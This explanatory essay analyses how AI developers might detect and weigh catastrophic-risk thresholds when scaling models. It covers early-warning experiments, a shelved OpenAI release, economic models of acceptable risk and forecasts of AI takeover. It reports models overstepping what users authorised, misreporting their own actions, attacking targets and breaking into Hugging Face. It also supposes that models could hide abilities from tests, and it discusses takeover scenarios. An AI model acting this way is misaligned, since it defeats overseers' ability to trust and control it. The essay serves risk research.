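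Howe measured false alarms using models that could never learn induction. Some trained on text without any repetition, which gave them nothing to learn it from, and others had a single layer, which makes induction impossible. None of these models triggered the alarm. Howe then designed an artificial language in which the early component was useful even without induction, and the alarm went off in all ten models that couldn't learn induction. These false alarms disappeared when the test required an early improvement in the model's copying as well as the component, and the typical lead in that language was 1,900 steps.

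With the right alarm for each language, there were no false alarms in 33 such runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

Howe also tested the forecasts blind, fixing and publishing each rule before training the models it would apply to. The predicted interval contained the moment the ability appeared in 10 of 10 wider models trained on text with less repetition, and in 9 of 10 models trained on a new language. But when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, the gap between alarm and ability more than doubled, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps would have failed. The alarm instead came at a roughly constant fraction of the way to the ability, about 84 per cent. A rule based on that fraction held in 5 of 5 models in a third blind test, at a new learning rate.

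If this rule held for a large training run and the alarm came on day 50, the ability would appear between about day 55 and day 68. That might leave just enough time for one METR evaluation.

Howe gives several reasons why the rule can't yet be applied to frontier models. For most abilities of concern, nobody knows which component forms first. Developers train each frontier model only once and have no matching runs in which the ability was impossible, so they can't measure false alarms. A change in training method can also make the calibration inaccurate. In separate experiments, Howe found that the forecasters best at avoiding false alarms no longer gave advance warning when the training method changed. Nobody knows why the alarm comes at 84 per cent, or whether the figure differs for other abilities.

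The second obstacle may be the easiest to remove. A developer could train smaller models on data without the material a dangerous ability requires, and count how often the alarm still sounds. Howe considers a library of such runs the most useful thing developers could take from the study. The evidence so far comes from one researcher and concerns one harmless ability. However, the experiments all ran on a single consumer graphics card, so others can repeat them cheaply.

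### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had meant to offer it in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, for more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026).

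The alarm concerned the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, describes these as covering whether the model kept to what users had authorised and how it reported its own actions. These failings matter more in a model that works with less supervision. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had itself attacked simulated targets more often than earlier models, so doing no worse than it may be a low standard.

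The decision shows that a company will sometimes act on a warning even when doing so hurts its business. Jackson notes that it came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson thinks the decision was right but objects to a private company making it, because rivals under the same pressure may choose differently.

The tests came late as a warning about a threshold. By the time they stopped the release, the model already existed and could have done harm inside the company, as the model that broke into Hugging Face had done outside it. OpenAI also kept the underlying base model for future versions, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Nobody will learn from this case how often such alarms are right, because nobody can observe what an unreleased model would have done.

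## Applying the rules to the next increase in AI scale

A developer with a working model has to decide whether to train the next one with ten times the effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms. At the recent pace, a tenfold step takes about a year, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Gan reports that the computing power behind each new model has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, so it accounts for only a fourfold rise each year.

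Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that no catastrophic threshold exists, and a 10 per cent chance that it lies in each of the next six tenfold increases in AI scale. Suppose also that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value and, for now, that we can tell immediately when the threshold has been crossed. These figures and everything calculated from them are illustrative, not estimates of the danger of any real model.

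The first step carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If total value is now 100, the step is worth taking only if success would raise it above about 111, because a 90 per cent chance of 111 is worth about 100. Total value here means the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy, so the required gain is far larger than an 11 per cent rise in the developer's revenue.

| Tenfold step | Chance that no threshold exists, before the step | Risk of the step | Gain needed |
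|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 10% | 11% |
| Second | 44% | 11% | 12.5% |
| Third | 50% | 12.5% | 14% |
| Fourth | 57% | 14% | 17% |
| Fifth | 67% | 17% | 20% |
| Sixth | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| Seventh and later | 100% | 0 | Any |

If every step adds 15 per cent, a developer who looks one step ahead should stop after three steps, a plan worth about 106. But this prior violates the condition under which looking one step ahead is enough, because the risk vanishes after the sixth step. An eight-step plan is worth about 122, with a 60 per cent chance of ruin. The case for it depends on the assumption that the danger ends after six steps, which is the part of the prior with the least evidence.

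### Adding a test

Suppose the developer can test the present model for signs that the next one would cross the threshold. One version of the test misses 30 per cent of near thresholds and another misses 90 per cent. Both raise a false alarm 20 per cent of the time when the next step is safe.

| Miss rate | Result | Chance of this result | Risk of the first step | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
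| No test | | | 10% | 11% |
| 30% | Silence | 75% | 4% | 4% |
| 30% | Alarm | 25% | 28% | 39% |
| 90% | Silence | 81% | 11% | 12.5% |
| 90% | Alarm | 19% | 5% | 6% |

With the second test, danger is more likely when the test raises no alarm than when it does. This could happen if dangerous models recognised the test and hid what they could do.

A developer who expects the step to add 10 per cent would hold without a test. With the first test, going ahead only if it gives no warning raises the expected value from 100 to 104, at a total risk of 3 per cent. If the test's true miss rate is 90 per cent, the same policy is worth 98 and carries a 9 per cent risk. In that case, using the test leads the developer to take a bad gamble they would otherwise have avoided. Frontier tests have such a short record of hits and misses that the developer can't be sure whether they have the better test or the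 worse one.

### When harm takes time to appear

If a catastrophe occurs on average two years after the threshold is crossed, the developer enjoys the benefits in the meantime. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, this lowers the gain needed to justify the first step from 11 per cent to 10 per cent.

Delay has a larger effect on what the developer can conclude from the past. Suppose the developer has already taken three of the six steps without a catastrophe.

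| History | Legacy | Chance that a catastrophe strikes within a year if the developer holds | Risk that the next step contains the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step a year, the third just taken | 22% | 9% | 11% |
| One step every three years, the third just taken | 15% | 6% | 12% |
| One step a year, then two quiet years | 9% | 4% | 13% |
| Any history, if a crossing shows at once | 0 | 0 | 14% |

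Fast scaling leaves a larger legacy because the latest models have had little time to do harm. If harm took 20 years on average to appear, the legacy after three yearly steps would be 29 per cent, just below the 30 per cent risk the steps carried at the outset.

This legacy hardly changes the decision about the fourth step. With a two-year delay, the step must bring a gain of 14.5 per cent to be worth taking if the legacy is 22 per cent, and 14.9 per cent if it is zero. The legacy matters more when deciding whether to keep running the newest model, because withdrawing that model might limit the harm from a catastrophe already on its way. To apply the rule, the developer needs priors for both the threshold and how long harm takes to appear, and has little evidence for either.

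### A limit without a boundary, a certificate without a margin

A fixed limit can be set without estimating probabilities, but it requires an estimate of the lowest plausible threshold. In the illustration, the threshold may lie within the next step, so a developer who follows the worst-case rule stays at the present scale, however large the gain. To allow the step, somebody would have to rule out a threshold between the present scale and ten times that. The planetary boundaries started from ranges that scientists had estimated for the Earth system, but no such range exists for AI scale, and the computing cutoffs in European and American rules don't supply one.

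Certified exploration requires a measurable margin that shrinks gradually. Suppose a model scores 10, give or take 5, on a test of some dangerous ability, and a score of 50 would be catastrophic. If the score can rise by at most 15 points with each tenfold increase in scale, the developer can certify more than two such increases as safe.

ARC-AGI-3 puzzle scores rose 70 points between March and November 2026, which supports a much higher limit. At the pace Jones gives, effective compute grew by about two-thirds of a tenfold step in that time, so scores rose by roughly 105 points per step. Under a limit that allows for such a rise, the developer can certify only a third of a step, or slightly more than a doubling. The developer would double effective compute, test again and recalculate.

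This is more useful than a yes or no to the tenfold step, and many developers could follow it. But it assumes that a dangerous ability can't rise faster than scores on a set of puzzles did. If the ability jumped suddenly, the certificate would be false.

### How much wealth would justify the risk

Whether a step could raise total value by 11 per cent depends on how much better off people become by growing richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), puts the choice in one line. Society should keep using a risky AI as long as

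δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate that the AI makes possible, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. With growth of 10 per cent a year, a 1 per cent risk costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption and is worth taking. A 2 per cent risk costs 12 per cent and isn't.

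The value of life rises as people grow richer, so even a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction eventually becomes too large. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity has a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a 2 per cent yearly risk, society should stop at once. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", and no expert could confidently say which is closer to the truth.

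Many economists think that extra consumption loses its value faster than this. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how fast. It is 1 for logarithmic utility, and above 1 there is a ceiling on the well-being that wealth can bring. In Jones's simplest model, consumption must almost double to justify the 10 per cent risk of the first step if the coefficient is 1, and triple if it is 2. If it is 3, no amount of wealth is enough, because the ceiling is only 8 per cent above present well-being.

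Jones's fuller model assumes that people would grow 2 per cent richer each year without AI, and it includes the possibility that AI helps them live longer. The table gives the largest one-off extinction risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
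| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. These limits apply to adopting AI as a whole, so the combined risk of the steps in the illustration has to stay within them. A limit of 29 per cent would allow the first two steps, which have a combined risk of 20 per cent, but only if those two steps delivered both the growth and the longer lives. If the benefits arrived only at the sixth step, the total risk would be 60 per cent, which is above every limit in the table except the one for infinite consumption with a coefficient just above 1.

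### A limit of a quarter of one per cent

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far stricter limit. In their baseline, growth is 30 per cent a year, the discount rate is 3 per cent and risk aversion is 1.5. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk only if it is below 0.28 per cent. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028 per cent.) With logarithmic utility, the limit is about 45 per cent.

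The baseline limit of 0.28 per cent is puzzlingly low, because this planner expects faster growth than Jones's and is less averse to risk than the one who accepts 4.9 per cent. It is low because Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people already consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which life is no better than death. Well-being is then within half a per cent of its ceiling, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption in their formula too, the limit rises to about 16 per cent, and the first step would be acceptable if it alone brought 30 per cent growth. The baseline is therefore strict mainly because of a choice of units for subsistence that few people would defend.

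All these limits apply to a choice between taking the risk now and never taking it. A planner who can wait may reject a risk well below the limit. With logarithmic utility, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45 per cent risk if the alternative were never getting fast growth, but would also accept a delay of about eight years to remove a 10 per cent risk completely. The developer in the illustration is choosing between proceeding now and waiting, provided there is something useful to do during the delay.

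### The cost of waiting to people alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delaying superintelligence could mean many avoidable deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than people might prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept them as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching it would therefore raise their life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

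A higher life expectancy doesn't make a gamble acceptable. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and adds risk aversion in later versions of the model.

The timing results are more relevant to a developer who can wait. Suppose safety research lowers the risk of a launch at a steady rate k, and people face a yearly death rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. Under Bostrom's simplest assumptions, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

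(m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the developer should go ahead once the risk is below about 19 per cent. The 10 per cent risk in the illustration is already below that threshold, so the developer should go ahead at once. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the wait is only 8 months. If research instead removes half of the remaining risk each year, the developer in the illustration should wait about 19 months, until the risk falls to 3.4 per cent.

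Other assumptions change these dates considerably. In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the 8-month wait grows to 2.6 years with a discount rate of 3 per cent, but disappears if life after the launch is also twice as good.

The model's death rate is also too high for a short delay, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is. The model gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, but about 62 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or about 1 in 130. At that rate, and with the slower research, an immediate launch makes sense only if the risk is below about 6 per cent, so the developer facing a 10 per cent risk should wait after all. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so a long delay would do more harm per year than a short one.

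Bostrom's argument applies most directly to the step that brings superintelligence. An earlier step would add few of the 1,400 years by itself, though delaying it might delay all the later steps. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, if it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it matters.

### Forecasts as priors

The illustration's prior is close to one prominent forecast for the next year but assigns much less risk to the years after. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own are in control and people can no longer stop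 them.

Christiano puts the risk of AI takeover at about 10 per cent over the next year (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026) and near 50 per cent over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). If both figures hold and progress continues at one tenfold step a year, the first step carries a 10 per cent risk and the next two carry about 25 per cent each. To justify that risk, each of the later steps would need to raise total value by about 34 per cent, compared with 12.5 and 14 per cent in the illustration.

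Other forecasts are far lower. Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk depended on the question asked. Growiec and Prettner reproduce a list of individual estimates from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. The table spreads each total evenly over six steps, an assumption none of the forecasters made.

| Forecast | Total risk | Risk of the first step | Gain needed |
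|---|---|---|---|
| "Superforecasters" | 0.38% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| AI researchers, lower median | 5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| AI researchers, higher median | 10% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 50% | 8% | 9% |
| Illustration | 60% | 10% | 11% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 95% | 16% | 19% |

The required gain varies about 300-fold, so the choice of forecaster can settle the decision before anybody has estimated the benefits.

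Forecasts are also hard to use as priors because they include a guess about what developers will do. A forecaster who expects developers to stop in time will give a low figure even if the next step is dangerous. If a developer goes ahead because the figure is low, the figure no longer holds, since it assumed that developers would stop. The prior has to be the probability of catastrophe if the developer takes the step, and few published forecasts include that probability.

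In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government arrives within a year. Together with the 10 per cent chance of a takeover, this suggests that if such a system did arrive, the chance of a takeover within the year would be about three in ten. This ratio is rough because the two figures come from different occasions. But it separates the chance of reaching a dangerous ability from the chance of losing control of it, which a developer can try to reduce without stopping development.

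### Is there a threshold at all?

Growiec and Prettner's account of how AI could end in extinction helps to show what the illustration's 60 per cent would involve. Their formula is

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI comes to outperform people at every economically valuable task, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. The chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start is p₃. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If p₁ and p₂ are each 90 per cent and p₃ and p₄ are each 50 per cent, the total risk is 61 per cent. If all four are 50 per cent, the total is 19 per cent, and the first of six equal steps would carry a risk of about 3 per cent.

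On this account, there may be no threshold because AI never becomes that capable, because people stay in charge, or because the AI's goals are good and remain correctable. The last two depend on what people do. Better alignment could move an AI threshold further away or remove it, whereas studying an ice sheet doesn't move its threshold. A developer who treats the AI threshold as fixed will undervalue waiting for safety research.

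*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an AI system that stays in a safe resting state while a randomly varying control parameter is below a threshold. Above the threshold, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one. If even a slight overshoot causes enormous harm, the chance of a very large loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. Keeping the parameter well below the threshold would then limit the chance of disaster.

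The model assumes that the threshold exists but gives little reason to believe it does. Perrier points to scaling laws, which show that an AI model's error falls as computing power rises. But the error falls smoothly, so scaling laws are poor evidence for a sudden jump.

The theorem also doesn't fit the paper's main example, in which the size of the jump grows with the square root of the overshoot. A small overshoot then does little harm, and a larger loss requires a larger overshoot, whereas the theorem requires the opposite. This matters to the developer because small steps give a warning only if minor harm comes before major harm.

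A third possibility is that risk builds up without any threshold. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the yearly chance of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption in an AI-run economy. This is a state hazard, so staying at any level is unsafe. With their baseline preferences, the planner would never accept such an AI. Three harmless steps would then give the developer much weaker evidence that the present level is safe than they do in the illustration.

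Economists who expect AI to raise growth only modestly doubt that it will bring either catastrophe or very large benefits. If they are right, the first step carries almost no catastrophic risk, but it also produces far less than Jones's 10 per cent growth. A developer who combines their low estimate of the risk with an optimist's estimate of the benefits is relying on inconsistent forecasts.

### Compute, capability or deployment

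A developer who is sure that a threshold exists still has to decide which quantity to limit. Perrier leaves open whether the control parameter is computing power, data, the system's ability to act independently or something else.

Computing power is the easiest of these to count, but it is only a proxy. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and computing power grows fourfold, better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 2.5. Freezing computing power would then stretch the next tenfold increase in effective compute from one year to about two and a half, if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. This helps explain why Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

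If the danger lies in capability, the developer should measure steps by what models can do. Equal multiples of compute needn't bring equal amounts of new ability, so a prior that assigns the same 10 per cent risk to each tenfold increase in compute may overstate the risk of some steps and understate that of others. But the developer doesn't know what the next model can do until it has at least partly trained the model.

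If the danger lies in deployment, the developer can safely train the larger model and test it before deploying it, instead of guessing from its predecessor how it will behave. Bostrom's advice to move quickly to the required capability and pause briefly before full deployment depends on this, since safety research should progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to work on.

A model can do harm as soon as it has tools and a way to reach other computers, as the unreleased OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face. "Deployment" therefore has to mean more than release to customers. For the developer in the illustration, the first risky moment may come during training or internal testing.
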